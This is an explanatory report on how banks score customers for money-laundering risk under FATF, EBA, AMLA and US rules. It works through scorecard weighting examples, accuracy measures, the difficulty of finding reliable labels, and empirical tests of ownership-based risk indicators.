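# Customer and product risk scoring in anti-money-laundering compliance: how it works, how accurate it is, and what it predicts for scoring users of AI APIs

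## What do banks score, and what is the score for?

Money laundering means handling the proceeds of crime so that they appear lawful. A drug dealer who mixes his cash into a restaurant's takings launders money, and so does an official who brings a bribe home from abroad as a loan from a company he secretly owns. Banks work with a broader definition. In *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, a review of the technical literature, Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) point out that under the international rules almost any contact with criminal proceeds counts, whatever the intent and however simple the transaction. They repeat an estimate by United Nations officials that laundering amounts to 2.1–4% of the world economy, a wide range, as one would expect for a hidden activity.

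Governments enlist banks because much of this money passes through accounts and hardly anyone else will report it. Laundering has no direct victim to notice missing money and complain, as a victim of card theft would, so it can run for longer before anyone notices. In the United States, banks' duty to help dates from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banks comply with that act mainly by filing two kinds of report, one on currency transactions and one on suspicious activity, according to FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter in a US regulator's examination manual. The second kind is called a suspicious activity report (SAR), or a suspicious transaction report in many other countries. The USA PATRIOT Act later made full anti-money-laundering programmes mandatory, according to *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of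 Terrorism Programs* (2026) by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau in charge of the rules.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an inter-governmental body established in 1989, sets the international standard. It first issued its Recommendations in 1990 to combat the laundering of drug money, and they now cover the proceeds of serious crime generally. More than 180 countries have endorsed them, according to the February 2025 version of FATF (2012). Their central principle is the risk-based approach, in which a bank identifies where its risks lie, applies more scrutiny where risk is higher, and may apply less where it is lower.

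The main argument for this is that banks have limited attention and resources. In FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for US bank examiners, regulators accept that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction that flows through it. Attention given to a pensioner's savings account leaves less for other accounts. Regulators have lately put more emphasis on letting banks do less where the risk is lower. FATF (2025) changed its standard so that countries must allow and encourage simplified measures in lower-risk cases, partly to help the roughly 1.4 billion people without a bank account. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a US rule, outlined in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), under which banks would direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 had already written this principle into law.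 The Federal Reserve followed with a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster's newsletter *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described these rules as proposals in October.

A bank that means to treat customers differently by risk needs some way of ranking them. That is the job of the score.

### Rating, monitoring and screening

Banks use three tools that outsiders often confuse: the customer risk rating, transaction monitoring, and the screening of names against sanctions lists.

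The customer risk rating is the score or tier, usually low, medium or high, that a bank gives a person or company for money-laundering risk. The bank bases it on risk factors, which are traits that raise or lower the rating and fall under customer type, geography, product and delivery channel. Jensen and Iosifidis write the rating as a function *ρ* that takes a list of facts about customer *c*, written *x<sub>c</sub>*, and returns one element of a set such as {low, medium, high}. This definition doesn't require the output to be a probability. A "high" rating ranks a customer above "medium", but it doesn't specify whether one in ten such customers launders money or one in ten thousand.

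The European Supervisory Authorities' *Risk Factors Guidelines* (2018), an earlier version of the European Union's guidance, define risk as the likelihood and impact of money laundering before the bank does anything to reduce it. A customer can therefore keep a high rating for years even if she behaves lawfully and the bank monitors her competently.

Transaction monitoring software checks account activity against rules or models and raises alerts, and an analyst must review each one. In Jensen and Iosifidis's version, a model estimates *F*(*x*), the probability that a transaction with features *x* should be reported, and the software raises an alert whenever *F*(*x*) is at least a threshold *ε*. Lowering *ε* produces more alerts to review. Traditional systems instead apply fixed if-then rules, such as "alert on any cash deposit above $10,000". The software can examine single transactions,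 whole accounts or whole customers. At the customer level, the first two tools can merge, since a bank could use a customer's estimated probability as her rating.

In sanctions screening, a bank checks the names of its customers and the parties to payments against lists of people and organisations that the UN Security Council or a government has designated. When it finds a listed person or organisation, it must freeze the money without delay, regardless of how likely they are to launder money. FATF describes the duties on sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction as strict requirements that are "not risk-based", and the European Supervisory Authorities left sanctions compliance out of their guidelines on risk. But FATF counts a link to a country under sanctions among its examples of higher geographic risk, so sanctions can raise the rating of a customer whose own name appears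 on no list.

### From account opening to a report

Suppose a woman buys a restaurant and asks a bank for a business account. The bank checks her identity against independent documents, finds out who ultimately owns the business, and asks what she wants the account for. Under the FATF standard, a bank that cannot complete these steps must normally refuse the account and consider reporting the applicant.

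The bank then rates her risk. Restaurants take a lot of cash, and FATF gives cash-intensive businesses as an example of higher risk. Her simple ownership papers count in her favor, but suppose she also regularly pays a supplier in a country with weak anti-laundering controls. The European Supervisory Authorities advised banks that one risk factor on its own need not move a customer into another category, so her rating depends on how the bank weights and combines the factors. In this example, the bank rates her as high risk.

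That rating determines whether she gets simplified, standard or enhanced due diligence, which are progressively more thorough levels of checks. Jensen and Iosifidis note that banks often also use the rating to decide how often to review a customer's file. A bank might review a high-rated file every year and a low-rated one every five years.

The third effect happens inside the monitoring software, so it is harder to see from outside. FFIEC describes systems that apply one rule to all accounts and then more refined criteria to a particular risk category. FATF suggests applying more controls, at different times, to higher-risk customers, and relaxing scrutiny of lower-risk customers below a reasonable monetary threshold. For example, a bank might set the alert for monthly cash deposits at $40,000 for most small businesses and $20,000 for those with a high rating. A high-rated restaurant owner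 who deposits $25,000 in a month would then trigger an alert, while a lower-rated florist who deposits the same amount would not. Anyone who later finds more alerts among high-rated customers has to allow for the bank's closer monitoring, which accounts for some of the difference.

A low rating offers no immunity, however. FATF rules out simplified measures as soon as the bank suspects laundering, whatever the customer's tier.

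Six months later the restaurant owner sells a flat, and the proceeds go into her account. The software raises an alert because the sum is far outside her usual activity. An analyst checks the sale contract and dismisses the alert. FFIEC names property sales, inheritances and gifts as lawful events that can set off a red flag, so it does not treat an alert by itself as a finding of suspicious activity.

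In the autumn a second alert arrives because she has made several cash deposits of about $9,000 each. US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, so launderers split large sums into smaller ones. FFIEC therefore gives, as an example of a useful filter, one that flags cash activity between $7,000 and $10,000. The deposits may still be honest takings from busy weekends. The analyst compares them with what a restaurant of that size would normally earn, reads the due-diligence file, searches public sources, and writes a recommendation. The facts behind the rating matter again here, because FFIEC instructs examiners to check whether the bank's decision takes all its due-diligence information into account.

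A senior employee or a committee then decides whether to file a SAR. For transactions of $5,000 or more, the bank must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the transaction may involve money laundering, or if the activity has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place; law enforcement investigates that. FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to look at the bank's process more than at individual decisions. The bank has 30 days to file after concluding that the activity is suspicious, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

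The bank is not allowed to tell the restaurant owner that it has reported her. Her account may stay open, though the bank should consider closing it after a series of reports. Jensen and Iosifidis observe that banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file. A report can still affect her later rating, because the European Supervisory Authorities listed an earlier suspicious transaction report among the risk factors related to a customer's reputation. A high rating can thus contribute to an alert, the alert to a report, and the report to another high rating, without anyone outside the bank having confirmed the suspicion.

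### Measures of accuracy

Judging any of these tools requires a few measures, which are easier to compare when calculated from the same example. The example here is a bank with 1,000 customers, 10 of whom launder money, and a system that flags 107 of the 1,000. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Launder money | Do not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System flags | 8 | 99 | 107 |
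| System does not flag | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all customers who are offenders, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of offenders that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged customers who are offenders, here 8 of 107, or about 7.5%.

Two other measures describe errors that affect innocent customers. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent customers the system flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of alerts that are false alarms, here 99 of 107, or about 92.5%. It equals one minus precision. Banks often say "false-positive rate" when they mean the false discovery rate. For example, the often-repeated figure that over 98% of alerts can be false positives, which Jensen and Iosifidis also cite, is a false discovery rate.

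The AUC ("area under the curve") applies to scores before anyone has chosen a threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random high-risk case above a random low-risk one. Pairing each of the 10 launderers with each of the 990 other customers gives 9,900 pairs. If the launderer has the higher score in 8,910 of them, and no pair ties, the AUC is 0.9. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because every pair contains one customer from each group, the AUC does not depend on how rare launderers are, so a model with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when launderers are rare.

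### What counts as the right answer

The table depends on knowing who the ten launderers are, which nobody in a real bank does. Researchers instead use a label, which is the recorded answer they train or test a model on. The word "label" covers at least four different things.

The label may be the bank's own earlier rating. Rambharat and Tschirhart, in a study that Jensen and Iosifidis review, modelled the ratings that a US financial institution had given 494 clients over 13 periods, which were low, medium or one of two kinds of high. A model that reproduces such ratings perfectly has learned how the institution rates clients, but its accuracy doesn't show whether those ratings are correct.

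A second kind of label is the analyst's decision to dismiss an alert or pass it on. This reflects a person's review of the case, but it exists only for cases that raised an alert. A filed SAR goes further and records that the bank found the activity suspicious enough to report. That is still only a suspicion, and FATF asks countries to protect those who report in good faith "regardless of whether illegal activity actually occurred".

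A conviction is the closest thing to proof that a customer laundered money, but convictions are slow and rare, so researchers often use weaker evidence. Colladon and Remondi, for example, labelled 288 clients of an Italian factoring firm (a company that buys other firms' unpaid invoices) by whether they could connect each client to a money-laundering trial.

A recall of 80% therefore means different things depending on what the model is tested against. If it is tested against the bank's ratings, it has found 80% of the customers the bank already considered high-risk. If it is tested against SARs, it has found 80% of those the bank reported, and if against convictions, 80% of those a court found guilty. None of these figures is the share of all launderers that the model found, because some launderers have a low rating, no report and no criminal record.

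The reverse error also occurs, when someone is labelled innocent only because nobody has investigated them. In another study that Jensen and Iosifidis describe, Badal-Valero and colleagues examined 335 suppliers to a company on trial for money laundering. Investigators had labelled 23 of them as colluders. The researchers trained their models with the other 312 labelled as honest, but assumed that some were not and hoped the models would flag those as colluders. Each dishonest supplier flagged this way would count as a false positive, even though it is the model's most useful output for an investigator.

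## How do country, product, channel and customer type become one score?

The restaurant owner's bank rated her as high risk by answering a list of questions about her, turning the answers into points and combining the points into one number. European guidance covers the questions in detail and sets a few firm rules for combining the points, but it leaves the number of points for each answer almost entirely to the bank.

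The questions come from *Guidelines on ML/TF risk factors* (ML/TF means money laundering and terrorist financing), which the European Banking Authority (EBA) issued in March 2021 to replace the three European Supervisory Authorities' 2017 text. Luxembourg's financial regulator, CSSF, annexed the 2021 guidelines in full to a circular for the firms it supervises. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is taking over this work. According to the list of legal instruments that AMLA updated in July 2026, the EBA guidelines apply until AMLA replaces them. The list shows no draft on customer risk factors, though AMLA has a mandate to write one (Beashel, 2026, *AMLA Consults On EU AML Business Risk Assessment Guidelines*).

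### The four groups of questions

**Customer type** covers the customer's business activity, reputation, and what the EBA calls nature and behaviour. The EBA applies the same questions to the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. For business activity, the bank asks about links to trades that take a lot of cash, to casinos and dealers in precious metals, and to sectors prone to corruption, such as construction, arms and public procurement. It also asks whether the customer is a politically exposed person (PEP), someone with a prominent public function, such as a minister. A stock exchange listing lowers the risk if the company must disclose its owners, because that makes it easier to check than a private company.

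To assess a customer's reputation, the bank looks for press reports of crime, past asset freezes and earlier suspicious transaction reports. It should judge an allegation by the quality and independence of its source and by how often it recurs over time. A clean criminal record may not be enough to dismiss an allegation, so an allegation not proven in court can still raise the customer's risk score.

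The questions on behaviour are the most open-ended. The EBA asks whether the customer wants an unreasonable degree of secrecy or seems to be keeping transactions under a legal threshold, and whether there is a commercial reason for a company's complicated ownership structure. It also asks whether someone who can't prove her identity has a legitimate reason, such as being an asylum seeker. Firms can't answer many of these questions on the day the account opens.

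**Geography** means the countries where the customer lives or is established, mainly does business, or has relevant personal, business or financial ties. The bank judges them by the strength of their anti-laundering controls, the level of terrorist financing, their openness about tax and company ownership, and the prevalence of crimes that produce money to launder, such as corruption and drug trafficking. It can draw on FATF's evaluation reports, corruption indices and the United Nations' *World Drug Report*. The EBA warns that a country's membership of FATF does not prove its controls work.

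Which of these factors matters most depends on the customer. If a customer earned their money abroad, the level of crime in that country and the effectiveness of its legal system are particularly relevant. If the customer is a bank, the quality of supervision in its home country matters more, and for a trust, the country's tax transparency does. The same country could therefore deserve a different number of points for different customers. A table that gives each country one fixed number is easy to maintain but can't reflect these differences.

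For **products**, the EBA's headings are transparency, complexity and value. The bank asks how far a product lets the customer or owner stay anonymous, as with bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. It also asks whether outsiders can pay into the account or give instructions on it, and whether the bank knows who they are. A trade-finance deal, which may involve several parties in several countries, is more complex than regular payments into a pension fund. Products that take a lot of cash or encourage large transactions raise the risk, and a cap on transaction size can lower it.

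The **delivery channel** is how the customer reaches the bank. If the bank identifies the customer remotely, it asks whether it used a reliable method and took steps against impersonation. Opening an account by video link does not automatically add risk, so the bank has to assess whether it does. If a broker introduced the customer, the bank asks whether the broker is also subject to anti-money-laundering law, whether anyone supervises it, and whether it will hand over identity documents immediately. The broker will have checked the customer for its own purposes, which may differ from the bank's.

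The EBA doesn't assign points to any of these questions. It also says that the lists are not exhaustive and that it doesn't expect a bank to consider every factor in every case. So the bank must decide how much cash makes a business cash-intensive, and how to combine a dozen answers about one customer into a single number for the group. It could use the highest-risk answer, on the theory that one serious problem is enough to justify a high score, or an average, which lets good answers offset bad ones.

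### The scorecard

Suppose the bank has done this and now has one number of points, *x<sub>i</sub>*, for each group *i*. A scorecard gives each group a weight, *w<sub>i</sub>*, and adds up the products:

*S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + *w*<sub>4</sub>*x*<sub>4</sub> = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*

If the weights add up to 100%, *S* stays on the same scale as the points. The bank then divides the scale into tiers. In this invented example, points run from 1 (lowest risk) to 5 (highest). A customer with a score of 3.5 or more is high risk, one below 2.5 is low risk, and anyone in between is medium.

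The bank gives the restaurant owner 4 for customer type because of the cash, 3 for geography because she regularly pays a supplier in a country with weak controls, and 3 for product because she has an ordinary business account that accepts cash deposits. Suppose she also applied online through a broker, and the bank gives her 4 for channel. The table shows her score under two sets of weights, which are identical except that the first two are swapped.

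| Group | Points | First weights | Contribution | Swapped weights | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer type | 4 | 35% | 1.40 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Geography | 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 35% | 1.05 |
| Product | 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Channel | 4 | 15% | 0.60 | 15% | 0.60 |
| Score | | | 3.50 (high) | | 3.40 (medium) |

The woman's points are all 3s and 4s, so her score equals 3 plus the combined weight of customer type and channel, the two groups in which she has a 4. She is high risk at any bank that gives those two groups at least half the total weight, and medium risk at any bank that gives them slightly less. Two banks could agree on every fact about her and give her the same points, yet treat her differently for years.

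The choice of points affects the score as much. If the bank had averaged the 5 for her cash business and the 1 for her simple ownership papers, she would have got 3 for customer type and a total score of 3.15, which is medium. If it had used the higher number, she would have got 5 for customer type and a total score of 3.85.

A customer with 5 points for geography and 1 for everything else scores 0.35 + 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 2.0 under the first weights, which is low, and only 2.4 under the swapped weights. Geography has the worst possible score, but the low scores on the other factors bring down the average. Whether that is a mistake depends on the customer. A pensioner whose family lives in a high-risk country and who wants a plain savings account may well belong in the low tier. The EBA gives a similar example, in which a bank decides that a customer's personal links to such a country matter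 less in light of the product he wants. But the formula gives the same 2.0 to anyone with those points, including someone whose money all comes from a high-risk country.

Any plain weighted sum has this limit. The EBA defines risk factors as variables that raise or lower risk "either on their own or in combination", but a sum can't express a combination. A cash business may be harmless, and so may frequent transfers abroad, but a cash business that sends its takings abroad every week deserves a closer look. The bank has to add a separate rule to catch that. Overlap between the groups can also make the sum count the same fact more than once. A foreign customer is more likely to apply remotely and to use international transfers, so being foreign may add points under three headings.

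### European rules on weighting

The EBA lets banks choose their own weights but imposes several conditions. Most of these are meant to prevent scorecard problems that the invented example can illustrate.

The first condition is that no single factor should have undue influence on the weighting. This makes it harder to catch customers who are extreme in only one respect. A customer with 5 points in one group and 1 in the others has a score of 1 + 4*w*, where *w* is the weight of that group. The score reaches the high-tier threshold of 3.5 only if *w* is at least 62.5%, which is more than the weight of all the other groups combined. So a bank that keeps its weights balanced can't rely on the sum to put a customer in the high tier for a single reason, even a serious one.

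EU law nonetheless requires special treatment for some customers because of a single factor. A bank must always apply enhanced due diligence to a politically exposed person. The European Commission also keeps a list of high-risk countries outside the EU whose controls have strategic deficiencies, and business involving them requires enhanced measures too. The EBA does not allow a bank's weighting to overrule the situations that the law always treats as high risk. In practice, the bank applies an override rule after adding up the score, so the final rating is the higher of the scorecard's tier and the tier the law requires. If the customer with the score of 2.0 is a foreign minister, the bank must therefore rate him high risk.

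For geography, the legal override applies only to countries on the Commission's list. The EBA distinguishes these from "jurisdictions associated with higher ML/TF risk", which a bank identifies through its own assessment and which the law doesn't automatically rate high. A bank that wants every customer with 5 points for geography in the high tier therefore has to write that rule itself, and the rule would also put the pensioner in that tier.

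Another condition is that the weighting must leave it possible for a customer to come out as high risk. Suppose a savings bank uses the first set of weights, offers only simple accounts and opens them only in its branches. Every customer scores 1 for product and 1 for channel. Even someone with 5 for customer type and 5 for geography reaches only 1.75 + 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 3.4, so no customer is rated high risk without an override. A small bank could easily cause this by accident if it copied its weights from a large one with riskier products.

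Profit must not influence the rating either. A bank may be tempted to rate a customer lower because a high rating makes the customer more expensive to serve, and the extra questions may drive away a lucrative one. If the bank in the example moved its cut-off from 3.5 to 3.6, it would avoid enhanced checks on the restaurant owner and everyone else in that band. The condition is awkward to apply because a bank with enough staff to examine 500 customers closely has an obvious reason to set the cut-off where about 500 qualify. Under the EBA's wording, the bank has to justify the cut-off on the basis of risk and then find enough staff to examine the customers who qualify.

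Banks must also be able to override any score their software generates, and to document why. These overrides are individual judgements, unlike the automatic legal rules. An employee might raise the rating of a customer whose explanations keep changing, or lower the restaurant owner's after visiting the restaurant and finding it busy. The EBA doesn't cap how far an override can move a rating. The written reasons matter because an outsider who sees only the final tier can't tell whether the formula or an employee produced it.

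Many banks buy their scoring software. They must understand how it combines and weights the factors, be satisfied that the scores reflect their own understanding of risk, and be able to show this to their supervisor. A bank would be unable to comply if its vendor withheld the weights as a trade secret.

### An official formula, for rating banks

No European authority has published a scorecard for customers, but AMLA has published one for banks and other financial firms, which supervisors will use to decide where to concentrate their inspections. It is in the *Draft RTS on the assessment of the inherent and residual risk profile*, which AMLA finalised in December 2025. (RTS are regulatory technical standards, detailed rules that become binding once the European Commission adopts them.) National supervisors had been using different methods, so their results were not comparable. The draft would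 apply from 31 December 2027, and supervisors would have to complete the first ratings within nine months.

The method uses the same four groups. Supervisors collect figures such as the number of a bank's customers who are PEPs, the number of companies among them with complex structures, and the value of the prepaid cards it issued. Most firms should have to supply no more than 100 to 150 such figures. The supervisor turns them into indicators and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 4, using fixed thresholds. It then takes a weighted average within each group:

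group score = Σ *w<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>j</sub>*

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the score of indicator *j*, and its weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is a whole number from 1 to 5. For products, the supervisor first scores sub-groups such as payment accounts, lending and prepaid cards, and then averages those scores.

Unlike an ordinary scorecard, AMLA's method gives a group more weight the higher its score. A bank might score 2 for customers, 2 for products, 1 for distribution channels and 4 for geography, which gives a plain average of 2.25. AMLA left the actual weights out of the draft so that it can revise them for each review cycle. In the simplest version, each group's weight would equal its score, and the combined score would be (2×2 + 2×2 + 1×1 + 4×4) / (2 + 2 + 1 + 4) = 25/9, or about 2.78.

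The difference is enough to move the invented bank from medium risk under the plain average to substantial risk under the score-dependent one. The cut-offs divide the scale from 1 to 4 into four equal parts. A firm scoring below 1.75 is low risk, one from 1.75 to just under 2.5 is medium, one from 2.5 to just under 3.25 is substantial, and one at 3.25 or above is high.

Score-dependent weights would also change the result for the customer with 5 points for geography and 1 for everything else. If each group's weight equals its points, his score is (25 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 3.5, which is high on the customer scale used above, even without an override rule. But the pensioner with family abroad also becomes high risk, although the EBA says an isolated factor need not have that effect. These weights suit supervisors, who can afford to review a safe bank needlessly and for whom missing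 a risky one is a serious mistake, but it is less clear that they suit a bank with millions of customers.

A supervisor who thinks a firm's score is wrong may change it by at most one level and must record the reason. The adjusted score is the edge of the new level nearest to the original score, so raising the invented bank from substantial to high would make its score 3.25. The EBA sets no limit this tight on overrides of customer ratings.

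The score so far measures inherent risk, the risk before the firm does anything about it. The supervisor next scores the firm's controls on the same scale, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst, and again gives the worst areas more weight. AMLA allows more human judgement here because it considers automated scores alone an unreliable guide to the quality of controls. If the controls score is no higher than the inherent score, the residual risk is the average of the two. Otherwise, the residual risk equals the inherent risk, because bad controls do not add risk. With an inherent score of 2.78 and a controls score of 2, the invented bank ends at 2.39, or medium. Averaging also limits how much good controls can lower the score. A firm with the maximum inherent score of 4 and perfect controls gets (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, which is still "substantial" unless the score is adjusted.

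AMLA has also written guidelines on how firms assess themselves. The draft that Beashel describes would have firms analyse at least the same data points and choose a method in which no single factor disproportionately drives the outcome. This seems at odds with a formula that deliberately gives the worst group more weight, although "disproportionately" is loose enough to allow both. AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026, along with guidelines on monitoring customers (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*). According to *Risque anti-blanchiment*, in the Luxembourg business magazine Paperjam, the main change is that firms must now demonstrate how their controls reduce their risks. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), finalised in September, set out what information firms must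 collect for standard, simplified and enhanced due diligence. None of this replaces the EBA's rules on how to weight the factors for an individual customer.

### Where the weights come from

American regulators give banks even more freedom. Under the FFIEC manual, a bank should understand the money-laundering risk of each customer and have a process detailed enough to separate customers whose risks differ significantly. The manual requires no particular tiers or formula, and it treats no single indicator as decisive. Its usual risk categories are products, services, customers and geographic locations, with no separate category for delivery channels. As with decisions to file a SAR, examiners look mainly at the process. They should not normally criticise one customer's rating if the process is sound and the bank has followed it. A US bank may use the four-part scorecard described here, a decision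 tree or a written judgement for each customer.

So in both Europe and the United States, someone at the bank or its software vendor has to decide how much each factor counts, such as 35% for customer type and 15% for channel. These weights mostly come from expert judgement. The EBA asks for "an informed judgement" about how relevant each factor is, and expects the weights to vary between firms, products and types of customer. It says the judgement should draw on risk assessments published by the Commission and national governments, warnings from law enforcement, the reasoning behind regulators' fines, and the bank's own experience. For example, a compliance team might read in its government's assessment that criminals favour cash businesses, and raise the weight of customer type from 30% to 35%.

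Such sources can support the direction of a change much better than its size. A government report may be good evidence that cash businesses carry more risk than salaried employees, but it isn't evidence for a weight of 35% rather than 32%. That difference decides the restaurant owner's tier, since her score is 3.47 if the three percentage points go to geography. The 1-to-5 points also only rank the answers, but the formula treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and nobody has measured whether it is.

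A bank can explain expert weights to a supervisor or a customer, change them the week a new threat appears, and set them without any proven cases of laundering among its own customers. Learning the weights from past cases instead requires labels, which bring their own difficulties. Neither approach by itself shows that customers with high scores launder more money than the rest.

### Static and dynamic ratings

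A static rating uses the facts the bank collected when the customer opened her account, and it stays the same until the next scheduled review. A dynamic rating updates the points *x<sub>i</sub>* in the formula when those facts or the customer's behaviour change.

A purely static rating can go out of date between reviews, and the problem is worst for low-risk customers because they are reviewed least often. Suppose a bank reviews low-risk customers every five years, and a low-risk florist sells her shop in the first year to a company with hidden owners. For the next four years, the shop's rating is still based on the florist's ownership. A high-risk customer's rating, reviewed annually, would be out of date for a year at most.

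Under the EBA's guidelines, a European bank sets a date for reassessing each customer based on the customer's risk, but it must update the assessment as soon as possible if it learns of a new or increased risk before then. It should also record information that could affect a rating, such as internal reports of suspicion and observations by branch staff. AMLA's draft guidelines on monitoring keep this mix of scheduled and event-driven reviews, according to A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026). Abbott Pugh stresses that, under the final version, a bank ought to notice a change of owner, as in the florist's case. Under the US manual, a bank should likewise update its information when ordinary monitoring turns up something relevant to the customer's risk. None of these rules requires a bank to recalculate every score each night,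 although software makes that possible.

A bank can build a dynamic rating by adding a fifth group for account behaviour. Suppose it gives behaviour a weight of 20% and shrinks the other four weights in proportion. The restaurant owner's original 3.5 now contributes 2.8, and each point for behaviour adds 0.2. If her account is quiet and she gets 1 point, her score falls to 3.0 and she becomes a medium-risk customer. If she gets 4 points because of large unexplained deposits, her score rises to 3.6 and she stays in the high tier.

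This rewards honest customers who look risky on paper, but a patient launderer can benefit too. He keeps the account quiet for a year, drops to the medium tier, and then operates under its looser alert thresholds. New customers are also a problem because they have no behaviour to score. Giving them 1 point treats missing information as evidence of low risk, while giving them 5 penalises them for being new.

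If the bank counts alerts as behaviour, high-rated customers can keep their high ratings just because the bank monitors them more closely. The bank can reduce this effect by scoring only behaviour that it measures in the same way for everyone, such as cash deposits as a share of turnover.

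## Do high scores single out the customers who launder money?

A bank can follow every rule about weighting and still give its highest scores to the wrong customers. Checking for this means comparing the scores, or the factors behind them, with evidence from outside the bank, such as prosecutions. Researchers have rarely managed this, and their tests mostly concern companies, so they are little help in judging the scores of private customers like the pensioner.

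### McKinsey's claim

*Flushing out the money launderers with better customer risk-rating models* calls risk scores "notoriously inaccurate" because they miss some high-risk customers and often put thousands of low-risk ones in the high tier. The article gives no dataset or error rate for this. Its main figure is that a newer approach reduced the number of customers wrongly rated high by 25 to 50% "in some cases", but it doesn't give the number of cases or explain how anyone established that the ratings were wrong. The article's publisher, the consulting firm McKinsey, also sells advice on replacing these models, so it benefits if banks think poorly of the ones they have.

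Since American authorities won't confirm which of the reported customers laundered money, McKinsey suggests that a bank get labels for a better model by having investigators review perhaps 1,000 files and mark each customer as high or low risk. A model fitted to those labels is more accurate in the sense that it agrees more often with the investigators. The investigators may well judge better than a formula based on a few fields, but they may also share the beliefs of the people who wrote the formula.

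Some of the errors McKinsey describes are obvious without outside evidence. One bank's system rated many customers high risk because they gave their occupation as "doctor" or "MD" and the software recognised only "physician". Correcting this helped cut the backlog of enhanced checks by more than 10%. According to McKinsey, at many institutions more than half the cases reviewed are in the high tier only because of poor data. But even if that is roughly right, it doesn't show whether the risk factors point to launderers when the bank records them correctly.

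### Customer type

The largest outside test comes from Transcrime, a crime research centre at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore in Italy. *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies* (Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues, 2021) scored 3,064,089 companies in nine European countries from 1 to 5 on each of three indicators. The first was complexity, the number of layers between a company and its ultimate owners compared with companies of similar size in the same sector. The second was the share of owners and intermediate companies from countries on FATF's lists or the EU's tax lists. The third was the share of ultimate owners that were trusts, foundations or similar vehicles that can hide the people behind them.

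The researchers then checked whether the company or its owners appeared on a sanctions list or in a commercial database of enforcement actions, such as arrests, judgments and seizures. These labels don't depend on any bank's opinion, but they aren't proof of money laundering, because the enforcement records cover all kinds of crime.

A logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much as a scorecard does and turns the sum into a probability, flagged 83% of the sanctioned companies and 68% of those with an enforcement record, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.79. It did worse on owners with an enforcement record, with an AUC of 0.63 outside the United Kingdom and 0.55, barely better than chance, within it.

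There are good reasons to discount the best of these figures. Only 117 companies were under sanctions, so the researchers sampled them repeatedly until they had ten times as many records, and only then set aside a fifth of the records for testing. Nearly every sanctioned company in the test must therefore have been in the training data too. The model's inputs also included each company's country and sector. About 11% of the sanctioned companies were Maltese, compared with 0.2% of companies overall, so the model could score quite well without learning anything about ownership.

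The test samples were also half "bad" companies and half "good" ones, while in the full data about one company in 1,145 had an enforcement record. If the model's error rates held for all three million companies, it would flag about 830,000, of which about 1,800 would have a record. Its precision would be about 0.22%, two and a half times the base rate of 0.087%.

To see what each indicator contributed, the researchers ran simpler models with only the three indicators, then reran them leaving out one country at a time. The table gives the odds ratios for all nine countries and then without the UK. A ratio above 1 means companies with a higher score were more likely to be on the relevant list, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely. The figures between 0.9 and 1.1 are statistically indistinguishable from 1.

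| Outcome | Complex ownership | Links to listed countries | Trusts and similar owners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Company under sanctions | 2.66 / 2.59 | 2.09 / 9.82 | 0.94 / 0.84 |
| Company with enforcement record | 2.09 / 2.03 | 0.93 / 2.34 | 1.03 / 0.97 |
| Owner under sanctions | 1.36 / 1.62 | 0.35 / 4.88 | 0.50 / 0.28 |

Complexity is the most consistent indicator, with results in the expected direction in every row, with or without the UK. It failed only for enforcement against the owners of UK companies, where the ratio was 0.84. That label is hard to trust because it marks 51% of the UK companies in the data as having an owner with an enforcement record. Jofre and colleagues suggest that the database may cover Britain better than other countries.

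A more serious doubt is that investigators may look harder at complicated companies because they share the bankers' suspicions. Ferwerda and Reuter (2022) point out in *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks* that closed criminal cases in general reflect both how people launder money and what the authorities choose to investigate, and that separating the two takes a lot of work. The two can't be separated in Transcrime's data.

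The evidence doesn't support extra points for trusts and foundations. The ratios are close to 1 for companies and well below 1 for owners. The low figures for owners are probably misleading, though. If a trust conceals an owner's name, nobody can match it to a sanctions list, so the best-hidden owners would be counted as having clean records.

Sanctioned companies also tend to be in different lines of business from other companies. In the sample, about a third of the sanctioned companies were in finance or insurance, compared with 6% of companies generally, and 13% were in transport and storage, compared with 3%. None ran a hotel or restaurant. That should give the restaurant owner's bank little reassurance, because governments don't usually draw up sanctions lists to catch people who mix drug money into a restaurant's takings. Testing whether cash-heavy businesses are more likely to launder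 money would require a comparison with laundering cases.

In *Network analysis for financial crime risk assessment*, Jofre (2022) tested indicators of ownership networks on Maltese gambling companies and concluded that they help to find firms involved in financial crime. Because the test covered only gambling companies, it can help a bank compare their risk, but it can't show whether a company should get extra risk points for being in the gambling business.

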